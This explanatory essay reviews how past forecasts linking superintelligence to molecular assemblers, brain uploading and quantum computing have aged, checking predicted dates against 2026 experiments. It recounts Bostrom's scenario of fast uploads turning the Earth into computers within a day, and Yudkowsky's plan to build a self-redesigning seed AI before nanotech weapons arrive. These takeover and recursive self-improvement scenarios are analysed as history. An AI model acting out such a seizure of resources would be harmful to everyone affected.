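# How past AI risk forecasts tied to nanotechnology, quantum computing and brain emulation have aged

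## What was forecast, and how such forecasts can be judged

From the late 1980s to the 2010s, many people who expected machines to outthink humans tied that forecast to other technologies, chiefly molecular nanotechnology, whole-brain emulation and quantum computing. Some thought AI would need one of these. Others expected one of them to come first and be deadlier, or expected a superintelligent machine to use one as a weapon. By December 2026, capable AI ran on ordinary silicon chips, and nobody had built a molecular assembler or copied a human brain into software. A good deal of what these writers said can therefore be checked now, though less than one might expect.

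In this literature, superintelligence means an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The best-known argument that it might arrive abruptly comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good published a version of this argument in 1959, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), and in 1965 he called the process an "intelligence explosion". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the upheaval he expected to follow.

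Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build things using machines that place molecules precisely. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* compares it to an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, but a million times smaller and a million times faster. Its key device would be the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds other things, including copies of itself, by guiding chemical reactions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that an assembler would push molecules into place by physical force, whereas ordinary chemistry lets them meet in solution. It also notes that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, never thought assemblers could build everything that could exist. What companies now sell as nanotechnology is mostly materials science and has little to do with assemblers.

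Whole-brain emulation means scanning a brain in detail and running a computer model that reproduces its internal workings. The running model is called an emulation or upload. Bostrom (2005) describes the steps in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. First, either tiny machines scan the brain as they take it apart, or powerful microscopes scan thin slices of its tissue. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a large computer runs the result. If this works, the upload has the original person's memory and personality.

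A quantum computer uses quantum interference and is faster than an ordinary computer only on certain kinds of problems. Forecasters knew about this limit. In the 1998 *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that some problems would remain impractical to solve even for a superhuman machine with quantum hardware.

### Who made the forecasts

In 1986, Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing, and founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson to prepare the world for the technology. He had close ties to AI from the start. Drexler (2018) recalled in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky chaired his doctoral committee.

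The second meeting place was the Extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. It was tied to the Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in California. Muehlhauser credits the list with hundreds of discussions in which people proposed ideas that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Subscribers treated nanotechnology and machine intelligence as connected subjects. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to a public figure who had praised the technology in *Fortune*, arguing that its material benefits mattered far less than the enhancement of intelligence it would lead to.

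By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted an organisation of his own. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how the founders of the two institutes had found their money and volunteers, adding "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know". The following May he rushed out a paper on AI design in time for a Foresight gathering, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

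The last of the four bodies was the Future of Humanity Institute, a university department that Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. It studied, among other things, existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It closed in 2024, and Sandberg (2024) wrote what he called its epitaph, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Sandberg's report and Bostrom's history are both insiders' accounts, but they leave little doubt about who worked where.

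| Person | Up to 1999 | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Drexler | Co-founded the Foresight Institute | Joined the Future of Humanity Institute in 2011 |
| Nick Bostrom | Posted to the Extropians list; co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 | Founded the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Anders Sandberg | Regular on the Extropians list while a neuroscience student in Sweden | Researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute; wrote its 2008 plan for brain emulation with Bostrom |
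| Robin Hanson | Regular on the Extropians list | Research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute; wrote a book on a society of emulations |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Regular on the Extropians list | Co-founded the Singularity Institute; spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 conference on catastrophic risk |

The forecasters belonged to a small circle. In 1998 Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. They included the other four people in the table, as well as Good, Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and the argument then continued on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

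The Extropians' conversation about AI has never really stopped. In *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) was surprised by how much of the present debate about AI and existential risk he found in the list's archive. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported that More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More met online in January 2026 to argue about AI again.

When five people who have read each other's messages for years all expect assemblers to come before uploads, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be. The forecasters disagreed, often sharply, but mostly about what would follow from these technologies. Fewer of them doubted that the technologies would come.

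### The nanotech-uploading argument

On 8 September 1998, two days into Hanson's discussion, Bostrom sent the list a message of a few hundred words, *The nanotech-uploading argument* (Bostrom 1998). He wanted to show that one could argue for a singularity without assuming that anyone would work out how to write superintelligent software. His argument relied instead on copying a human mind and running it fast. Vinge had called such a mind, human in kind but much quicker, "weakly superhuman", and Bostrom claimed that "weak superintelligence" would be enough for a singularity.

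Bostrom starts from the premise that people get molecular nanotechnology, in the form of a general assembler, in the first half of the twenty-first century. Humans can then be uploaded, and assemblers can build computers fast enough to run an upload at high speed. Bostrom does not explain in the message how uploading would work, but in a draft for a list of frequently asked questions, posted a month earlier, he describes scanning the brain's synapses, which nanotechnology could do (Bostrom 1998). For the speed of the computers, he relies on Drexler, who had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a human brain.

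The next link is arithmetic. If the upload runs a million times faster than a biological brain, then one day of outside time gives it

1,000,000 × 1 day = 1,000,000 days, and 1,000,000 ÷ 365.25 ≈ 2,738 years.

Bostrom's figure of "more than two thousand subjective years" is safe because a speed-up of about 730,000 times would be enough. But it assumes that a computer with the capacity of a million brains could run one brain a million times faster. Such a computer could certainly run a million brains at normal speed, but speeding up one brain that much is harder because each step must also finish a million times sooner. A nerve cell takes roughly a thousandth of a second to fire, so the machine would have about a billionth of a second to work out what happens across the whole brain in that time.

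During those two thousand years the uploads "almost certainly" design better computers, and Bostrom names electronic nanocomputers and quantum computers. The scenario therefore doesn't need quantum computers to begin, since the uploads invent them. The argument does depend on the uploads having a laboratory that works at molecular speeds, because a one-hour experiment in a human laboratory would last 114 years for a mind running a million times faster than a human one. With their own laboratory and enough raw material, the uploads build themselves larger and faster computers, and machines to fetch more material. All this "can happen in less than 24 hours", after which they could, if they chose, turn the Earth into computers and launch self-copying space probes.

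Two days later Moss (1998), another subscriber, disputed each step of the message's argument. He thought that chaos played an important part in the brain and that digital computers simulate chaotic systems badly. This is probably his weakest point, since an upload would only have to think as the person might have thought, without reproducing every firing in the original brain. He also doubted that a mind on radically different hardware could be sped up at all. His best question was how many uploads it would take. He guessed that a lone human with unlimited time could not recreate the achievements of a whole society.

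Bostrom partly answered this in his August draft, where uploads multiply simply by copying themselves. But a thousand copies sharing one sugar-cube-sized computer would each run only a thousand times faster than a human, and would get less than three years of thinking out of a day. For a whole society of a thousand uploads to get two millennia of thinking each a day, they would need a thousand such computers, so the forecast again depends on the assembler.

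### Four kinds of claim

People on the list knew that forecasts like this one were hard to argue about. In the same week, Hanson (1998) complained that discussions of the singularity broke up into lists of possibilities, and that no single view got enough criticism to make progress. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that debate needed a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge. Mitchell Porter, in the *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, proposed collecting all the scenarios, listing the assumptions on which they differed, and arranging them in a grid. A simpler division is enough for judging Bostrom's message in hindsight. It contains four kinds of claim, and the evidence bears on each differently.

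A date claim is a forecast of when something will exist. Bostrom predicted that general assemblers would arrive in the first half of this century, so his claim runs to 2050 and has not failed yet. Vinge gave a narrower range, which is easier to prove wrong. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Some dates are not forecasts. Yudkowsky had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", but he described this as a target. A date can also be wrong without undermining the rest of a forecaster's case. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that hardly weakened his argument about machines designing better machines.

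The stronger kind of dependency claim is that one technology needs another, and the weaker kind is only that the other would make it easier. Bostrom made the weaker claim in his message, that assemblers would be enough for uploading. Sandberg (1998), answering a question on the list that April, made the stronger one. He thought uploading would probably not be feasible without nanotechnology, which would have to supply the computing power, the detailed knowledge of how brains work, and the scanner. A single counterexample can refute the stronger claim, and the slices and microscopes in Bostrom's later history were already a possible alternative to a nanotechnological scanner. The weaker claim is much harder to refute, because until assemblers exist, nobody can find out whether they make uploading easy.

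An order claim is a forecast of which technology will come first. Sandberg concluded that nanotechnology would arrive "a long while before uploading becomes possible", which follows if uploading needs nanotechnology. But the order could be right even if the dependency is wrong, because assemblers could come first and uploading could follow without using them. The weaker kind of dependency does not settle the order. In his own contribution to the comments on Vinge, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each lead to the other fairly soon, and that which would come first was an open question.

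The last kind of claim, the consequence claim, is about what follows once a technology exists. In Bostrom's message this is the transformation in under 24 hours, which drew the most criticism. Commenting on Vinge, Hanson argued that a faster clock gives the economy a one-time jump in output, which hardly implies faster growth from then on. Max More expected a "Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms. If they were right, the world would still take decades to change even if assemblers and million-fold uploads both arrived on schedule.

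More made an exception for the case where advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence. Bostrom granted that without nanotechnology, nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. Although they disagreed on most other points, both thought that how quickly superintelligence would change the world depended on whether nanotechnology came first.

The four kinds of claim are logically separate, except that a strict dependency claim also implies an order, but in practice an error in one can spread to the others. Sandberg gave an example in his comment on Vinge. If nanotechnology turns out slightly harder than many expect and comes in 2030 instead of 2020, he wrote, the computer industry will not wait for it. The industry might turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel, and might have gone in another direction by the time molecular chips are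 feasible. AI now runs on hardware much like what he described, with many processors working in parallel.

Most of Bostrom's message is conditional: if there are assemblers, then there are uploads, and if there are uploads with a molecular laboratory, then the rest follows within a day. Nobody has built an assembler, and a conditional forecast is not tested until its condition is met. The uneventful years since 1998 are therefore not evidence for or against the 24-hour timeline.

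Bostrom stated the condition flatly, writing "we get molecular nanotechnology" with no "if". He was more cautious about the conclusion, claiming only that the singularity would come no later than uploading. In a separate paper, he had estimated that computers would have enough power for human-level AI at some point between 2004 and 2024. He was among the more patient forecasters of assemblers, which several of his contemporaries expected well before 2050.

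## Molecular assemblers: the predicted dates and what happened

In August 1995, *Wired* magazine published five researchers' predictions of when a molecular assembler would exist. The dates averaged 2011, and all were much earlier than the 2050 limit in Bostrom's message three years later. All five dates have now passed, and nobody has built an assembler. How wrong the predictions were depends on what the researchers expected someone to build and how much of it exists today.

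### How an assembler was supposed to work

*Engines of Creation* contains Drexler's first popular description of a molecular assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. He pictured a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape of instructions and triggers the arm's movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material, and the arm presses each piece against the unfinished object, where a chemical reaction bonds it. A fast enzyme handles almost a million molecules a second, so Drexler expected about the same of the arm, and he thought an assembler could copy itself in roughly 1,000 seconds.

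The copying mattered more than the speed of any one arm. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build a one-gram object. But if the machines double in number every 1,000 seconds, they double 36 times in ten hours, and one assembler becomes

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion assemblers.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that assemblers could work because living cells already contain motors, cables and programmable machines built of protein and RNA, which work at ordinary temperatures despite constant jostling from heat. Some cells copy their DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations, because other machines proofread the result. Drexler concluded that assemblers "definitely are feasible". Cells do show that molecular machines can exist, but not that machines made of diamond, which no cell makes, would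 work as well.

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler tried to close that gap by calculating positional error, chemical damage and energy loss. The book includes a design for a minimal assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes in detail. The assembler has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, fits in a cube 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and floats in a liquid full of specially prepared molecules. Receptors in its wall grip these molecules by a standard handle and rotate them into a chamber filled with helium. Inside, a manipulator converts them into more reactive fragments and presses them onto the workpiece. Operators control the machine with pressure pulses in the liquid, which drive pistons set to respond at different pressures. The same pulses could run any number of assemblers in step.

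This machine is much slower than the one from 1986. It performs about 200 operations a second, or 17 million a day, so it takes about a day to build something as complex as itself. It can tolerate one error in 100 million operations. Freitas and Merkle, who wanted to see assemblers built, pointed out that Drexler had not described a way to separate the finished copy from its parent without disturbing the parent's interior.

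By then Drexler had largely lost interest in free-floating assemblers. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he wrote that tiny self-copying machines would be needlessly complex and inefficient. He now preferred the nanofactory, a desktop machine in which vast numbers of fixed molecular devices pass parts to larger ones. In *Nanosystems* he had calculated that such a system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

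### Proteins or probes

To build the first assembler, engineers would need tools that could already control molecules. Drexler preferred to make these tools from protein. In a cell, the ribosome joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, and the resulting chain folds into a working part. Engineers would learn to design chains that fold into the shapes they wanted. Biochemists in 1986 could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some despaired of designing new proteins soon. Drexler replied that designers could avoid the problem by choosing chains whose folding was unusually predictable.

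The protein machines would then build things harder than protein. Working in water, they would hold a large molecule and add small ones at chosen points, making tiny solid objects of ceramic, metal or diamond. Engineers would use those parts to make second-generation machines able to survive a vacuum or high heat, and these would be the true assemblers. Drexler thought competition would drive people to follow this path because every step would bring "immediate rewards".

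The other route starts from the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a very sharp tip so close to a surface that a small current crosses the gap. The current reveals the atoms underneath, and the tip can also push them around. In 1990 Don Eigler of IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. But pushing atoms across a surface doesn't bond them into a solid object. To do that, the tip needs a reactive molecule on its end that forms a bond exactly where the operator presses it. This process is called mechanosynthesis. Platt (1993), in *Nanotech*, quoted Merkle as saying that moving molecules with the microscopes of the day was like "trying to build a wristwatch with a sharpened stick".

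Drexler told Platt that he wanted vigorous research on both routes. Freitas and Merkle came to favour the direct one, using probes to build in diamond-like materials, while Drexler later leaned towards proteins and DNA. By 2015 he was proposing an intermediate machine, a sort of 3D printer that would work in solution. Its parts would be made of biological molecules, and it would have a resolution of about a nanometre. It would be too floppy to place small molecules accurately, but it might be able to build a machine that could.

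### The dates

Nobody could derive a date for molecular assemblers from Drexler's physics. The 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, which the Foresight Institute hosts online, says that technology timetables "can only be guessed at".

Drexler wrote in 1986 that these developments would sweep the world "within ten to fifty years". Merkle told Platt that, with the right decisions, there could be real results in perhaps twenty years. According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler advised in 1994 that anyone counting on the benefits should plan for twenty years, and anyone afraid of a competitor getting there first should plan for ten. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil named 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to appear, with factories using it widely by the end of that decade. In 2013 the historian James Burke imagined kits for a home fabricator being distributed in 2040.

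The table also includes two later and more sceptical estimates, from Hanson and from the physicist Philip Moriarty, who works with scanning probes.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | 1996 to 2036 | Open for ten more years |
| 1993 | Ralph Merkle | About 2013, for "real results" | Passed |
| 1994 | Drexler | 2004 or 2014, for planning | Both passed |
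| 1995, *Wired* | Richard Smalley | 2000 | At least 26 years too early |
| 1995, *Wired* | Robert Birge | 2005 | At least 21 years too early |
| 1995, *Wired* | J. Storrs Hall | 2010 | At least 16 years too early |
| 1995, *Wired* | Drexler | 2015 | At least 11 years too early |
| 1995, *Wired* | Donald Brenner | 2025 | At least a year too early |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil | 2025 | Passed |
| 2013 | Hanson | One to three more centuries | Open |
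| 2013 | James Burke | 2040 to 2042 | Open |
| 2014 | Philip Moriarty | Small 3D objects in about 2044; anything advanced later | Open |

Merkle in 1993, Drexler in 1994 and 1995, and Kurzweil in 2005 all predicted that molecular assemblers were about twenty years away. James Lewis of the Foresight Institute noticed a similar pattern in 2018 and wondered whether the technology would always look twenty years away. He also admitted that there was no sign that anyone was close. These forecasts probably didn't track laboratory progress, since twelve years of research from 1993 to 2005 should have shortened the wait.

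Drexler's 1986 range has not yet been proved wrong, mainly because it was so wide. Its midpoint is 2016, a year from the date he gave *Wired*, so he seems to have meant roughly the same thing both times. An assembler built by 2036 would make the range correct, but anyone who had planned for 2016 would still have been many years too early.

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the Nobel Prize in 1996, gave the panel's earliest date, 2000, but later became the best-known critic of molecular assemblers. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant something looser by "assembler" than Drexler did. MIT Technology Review presented him as one of many researchers who expected an immense impact from controlling materials down to a few atoms, and a chemist could believe that without believing in molecular robot arms.

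### Could it work at all?

In September 2001, *Scientific American* published both *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2001), which predicted that tiny robots would revolutionise manufacturing, and Smalley's two scientific objections. The first was that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling several atoms at once, and the fingers of a manipulator arm, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit around them all. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom that bonded to them strongly enough to be carried might not come off at its destination.

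Drexler and Smalley then argued by open letter in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. The introduction to the *Drexler Smalley Debate* says Smalley was also motivated by a belief that speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it. The Foresight Institute, which was Drexler's own and so not a neutral source, says more bluntly that Smalley feared for government funding.

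Drexler replied that Smalley had refuted a machine nobody proposed, one that would handle bare atoms and make every possible object. *Nanosystems* did not propose such a machine, but Smalley's version had a basis in what Drexler wrote in 1986. Drexler had described an arm that moved pieces into place "atom by atom (or group by group)", and under the heading "Universal Assemblers" he had promised machines that could build almost anything that natural law allows to exist.

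Two physicists who doubted Drexler's larger claims still thought Smalley had argued badly. Richard Jones of the University of Sheffield wrote in 2004 that the exchange had not produced the decisive refutation sceptics wanted. Moriarty said in 2011 that Smalley had misunderstood key parts of mechanosynthesis, and that bonding single atoms by mechanical force had been shown to work. He doubted that the method could be extended from a few well-chosen materials to "virtually anything".

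Official reviews reached different conclusions. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that most scientists believed self-copying nanorobots were impossible. They repeated Smalley's objections and added that collisions with surrounding molecules would make an assembler inaccurate, and that it might be unable to manage the energy its reactions released. But they gave the subject only about two pages, and addressed the self-copying robot far more than the factory design Drexler was defending by then.

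The US National Research Council examined the question more closely, because Congress had told it to. Its committee, which reported in 2006, identified no specific flaw in the calculations in *Nanosystems* but declined to rely on them, writing that no one could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets, which proved right, and to current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Its conclusion was much closer to a finding that the question needed experiments than to the informed verdict that Drexler, after twenty years, believed he had finally received.

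The question was still unsettled nine years later. Nick Beckstead interviewed five people, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty, for GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a short review from June 2015 connected with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle but disagreed about almost everything else. Drexler thought ten years might be enough for a well-funded programme with an agreed plan. Jones, Moriarty and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone expected dangerous or transformative versions to take longer. Beckstead acknowledged that the review relies heavily on the views of Drexler, who had been his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute.

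Hanson accepted Drexler's physics but disputed his timing. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and so had one to three centuries to go. Nobody knows how to measure that percentage, but at a constant pace his figures imply a somewhat shorter wait, of 63 years if 30 percent was complete and 243 years if only 10 percent was.

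Drexler answered that Hanson was extrapolating from the wrong field, materials science. Chemists and biologists had meanwhile gone from building precise structures of hundreds of atoms to building structures of many millions. He added that he had described the technology's potential and did not recall saying when it would arrive. This is odd given that he was on the *Wired* panel, but he was probably thinking of his latest book, *Radical Abundance*. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Drexler had argued carefully that nanotechnology was possible but had given little argument that it would come suddenly, even though much of his writing about its social effects assumed that it would.

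### What exists in 2026

The probe route has now produced the kind of experiment the National Research Council asked for. Nearly all of this work comes from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The company traces back to Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to a biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* of Damian Allis, a CBN scientist who joined Nanofactory in 2008. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on CBN's papers. In August 2025, Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* announced that the group had attached specially made molecules to silicon, ready to donate a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. The first results from building structures followed in 2026.

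The team effectively inverted the microscope. An ordinary one has a sharp tip above a flat sample. In the team's version, the probe ends in a flat piece of silicon that serves as the building site, and the tips are tall molecules standing on the surface below. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage of atoms and, at the top, a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used these molecules to place carbon at chosen points. They covered the building site with hydrogen to make it unreactive, then removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. They used a voltage to knock the iodine off one of the molecules, which exposed its carbon pair. With the voltage at zero, they brought the site and the molecule together in steps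 of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking a new image after each step, until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the two apart, the carbon stayed on the site. They used a fresh molecule for each pair.

It worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The researchers drew an X from nine pairs (18 atoms) and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding second pairs on top of earlier ones. Their most elaborate sequence put two such chains side by side in four steps, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. Multiplied together, those rates give about a 70 percent chance of completing all four.

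These results bear on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. Sticking is a real problem on bare silicon, without the hydrogen, because the carbon bonds almost as strongly to the tool as to the surface. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The team then shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which grips the pair more tightly. The new tool kept its carbon and removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. Smalley was right that stickiness matters, but he was wrong to treat it as fatal, because chemists can choose whether a molecular tool sticks, at least for these atoms and in these conditions.

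None of this is close to an assembler. The structures have no moving parts and do not build anything. Drexler's minimal design has 20 million atoms, about a million times as many as the X. It also requires an error rate of one in 100 million, while the best step measured by Cowie and colleagues failed in 2 of 73 attempts, a rate nearly three million times higher. At a 93 percent success rate per step, the chance of placing 100 carbon pairs in a row without a mistake is about one in 900. Error correction would help, and Blue and colleagues made a start by picking up stray silicon atoms. But people still placed the carbon with a large microscope, in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, using molecules that chemists had made in advance.

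Researchers have built much larger structures from proteins and DNA. In 2006, Drexler reported that they could design and make a precise DNA structure of a million atoms in one working day, and that making a new protein took weeks. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and researchers now use AI programs for much of this work. Drexler's 1986 prediction that protein design would become ordinary engineering has largely come true.

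The second half of his route has not happened. Nobody has made a programmable protein or DNA machine that builds harder machines, and Jones told GiveWell that it was completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, although he could not rule it out. DNA and protein structures also mostly assemble themselves as pieces drift together in water. This is an excellent way to make many copies of one design, but it is quite different from an arm that puts any suitable molecule wherever it is programmed to.

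### Why the dates were wrong

The critics' explanation is physics. Jones made the best case for it, without relying on Smalley's argument about fingers. At this scale surfaces stick together and everything shakes, so he suspected that rigid machines would work only in a narrow range of conditions. If that meant low temperatures and a vacuum, he wrote in 2008, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". The experiments of 2026 fit that description closely, though Blue and colleagues also removed silicon atoms at 77 kelvin, which is cold but much easier to reach. However, these are the first experiments of their kind, and researchers often start in the cold because it reduces movement. The experiments show that a few single operations are possible, but they are little evidence of whether a complete machine would be.

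Drexler blames research funding. By his account, researchers who studied coatings and small particles relabelled their work as nanotechnology, then dismissed molecular manufacturing altogether when they found that the public expected swarms of self-copying robots from them. He says that the founders of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2001, "took care to invite not one speaker, spend not one dime" on it. Other sources support at least part of his account. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, complained that scientists were using one name for two different fields. GiveWell found that the initiative had more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget, and that there was no focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing.

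The missing funding cannot explain every missed date. Smalley's date had passed before the initiative began, and Birge's came only four years after. Jones also disputed the claim that nobody had funded relevant research, since much ordinary nanoscience tested the assumptions in *Nanosystems* in detail. He thought the science was simply hard. As a rough check, CBN, a company devoted to this one goal, took 18 years from Allis's arrival in 2008 to report its first placements of carbon. That is much slower than Drexler's estimate of ten years to a working technology, but he had in mind a well-funded programme with an agreed plan, not a single company. More money would probably have brought the 2026 experiments forward by years, but it is much less likely that it would have produced an assembler by 2011.

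A better explanation is that Drexler expected each step towards the assembler to pay for the next, which was false on the probe route for decades. Seven years after Eigler's xenon letters, Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* reported that practical applications were still scarce. In *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (Bayesian Investor, 2022), the investor Peter McCluskey explained that companies stayed away because they would have had to wait perhaps ten to twenty years for a return and might not have kept it, since the first assemblers would help rivals build better ones. McCluskey concluded that the forecast had implicitly assumed a government capable of another Manhattan Project.

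Proteins brought immediate rewards through drugs and industrial enzymes, but a company that sells those has no particular reason to go on to build in diamond. Drexler also expected computing to be an early source of profit, and told Platt in 1993 that the first profitable uses would probably be molecular sensors and memory chips. Customers didn't wait for molecular devices. By Drexler's own count, computer power grew 10,000-fold in the twenty years after *Engines of Creation*, all of it from improvements to ordinary chips.

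This also explains much of the funding problem, since agencies and investors who want results within a few years will choose coatings over assemblers whatever they think of Drexler. The physical objections remain open because nobody has gone far enough along either route to learn whether heat and surfaces sticking together would stop a complete machine from working.

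## The argument for building AI before nanotechnology arrived

Anyone who took those dates seriously in the late 1990s, and who also expected assemblers to be deadly, had to decide what to do with the ten or fifteen years that seemed to remain. Yudkowsky, who was then about twenty, decided that the world should build a superintelligence first. He made the case in an essay, a book-length plan and a series of messages to the Extropians list. Put together, it runs as follows:

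1. Assemblers will probably exist by about 2010, and nobody can stop people from developing them.
2. Somebody will almost certainly use them as weapons, and the war that follows could kill everyone.
3. Only a mind much more capable than a human one could prevent that.
4. AI is the fastest way to create such a mind, since uploading will take decades longer.
5. Therefore, people who want humanity to survive should build a superintelligent AI as quickly as they can.

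The conclusion is hard to reject if the first four statements are true. But it also depends on an assumption Yudkowsky rarely stated, that hurrying would not make the AI much more dangerous.

### Why assemblers seemed to be winning

Yudkowsky had not always expected assemblers to come first. In his 1996 message about nanotechnology, he roughly estimated from the growth of computing power that the singularity would come around 2025. He told his reader that the era of merely human intelligence would end before nanotechnology became familiar.

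By 1999 Yudkowsky had reversed the order. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes that year's version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He knew of a graph that tracked the smallest pieces of material people could handle, and remembered it reaching single atoms in about 2035, but he discounted it because it predated the scanning tunnelling microscope and IBM's xenon letters. He also pointed out that laboratories could already make any protein they could specify, so 100 kilobytes of information from the future might be enough to produce nanotechnology overnight. That may be true, but nobody had that information, and the thought experiment doesn't indicate how long it would take to find. Nanotechnology did not arrive by 2010, so the graph has so far been more accurate than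 his guess.

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky told the list that his plan for reaching the singularity was online, with a target date of 2010. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) he proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start less intelligent than a human but could repeatedly redesign itself. He preferred 2005 to the 2010 target. Both years were deadlines, not estimates of when AI would naturally arrive. He wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

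Yudkowsky explained the deadlines in an appendix. He estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies sped it up. For nanotechnology, he began with 2015, the date Drexler had given *Wired*, and adjusted it for later news. This gave him a 95 percent chance of nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier, citing new breakthroughs and large investments. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading.

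These numbers put AI ten years behind nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought he could close the gap because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. He ruled out uploading because it was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up.

This forecast is easier to score than most from the period. A 95 percent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 leaves at most 5 percent for all later dates combined, including the possibility that it never arrives. Yudkowsky had taken one engineer's guess, moved it earlier, and given it a narrow range.

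### Why he expected a catastrophe

*Staring into the Singularity* refers to the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse". In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky worried much more about war than about grey goo, the accident in which self-copying machines consume the living world. He thought several built-in limitations of nuclear weapons made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotech weapons would lack those limitations. He expected armed forces to develop nanotech weapons at full speed, try to keep them from everyone else, and use them for blackmail or attack.

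Yudkowsky acknowledged that he found it difficult to picture exactly how the descent into chaos would happen, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or what it could do at each one. He still gave a "significant probability" to the death of all humanity, and perhaps of all life in the solar system.

One of the works he found convincing was *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud in the Foresight Institute's archive. Gubrud argues that if two roughly equal rivals have automated weapons factories, neither can risk being the second to start building. As their forces grow and meet at sea and in space, whoever strikes first gains an advantage. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone being mad or careless. But in Gubrud's scenario, advanced AI runs the factories. If that is what makes nanotechnology so dangerous,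 rushing to develop AI could help bring about the arms race it was meant to prevent.

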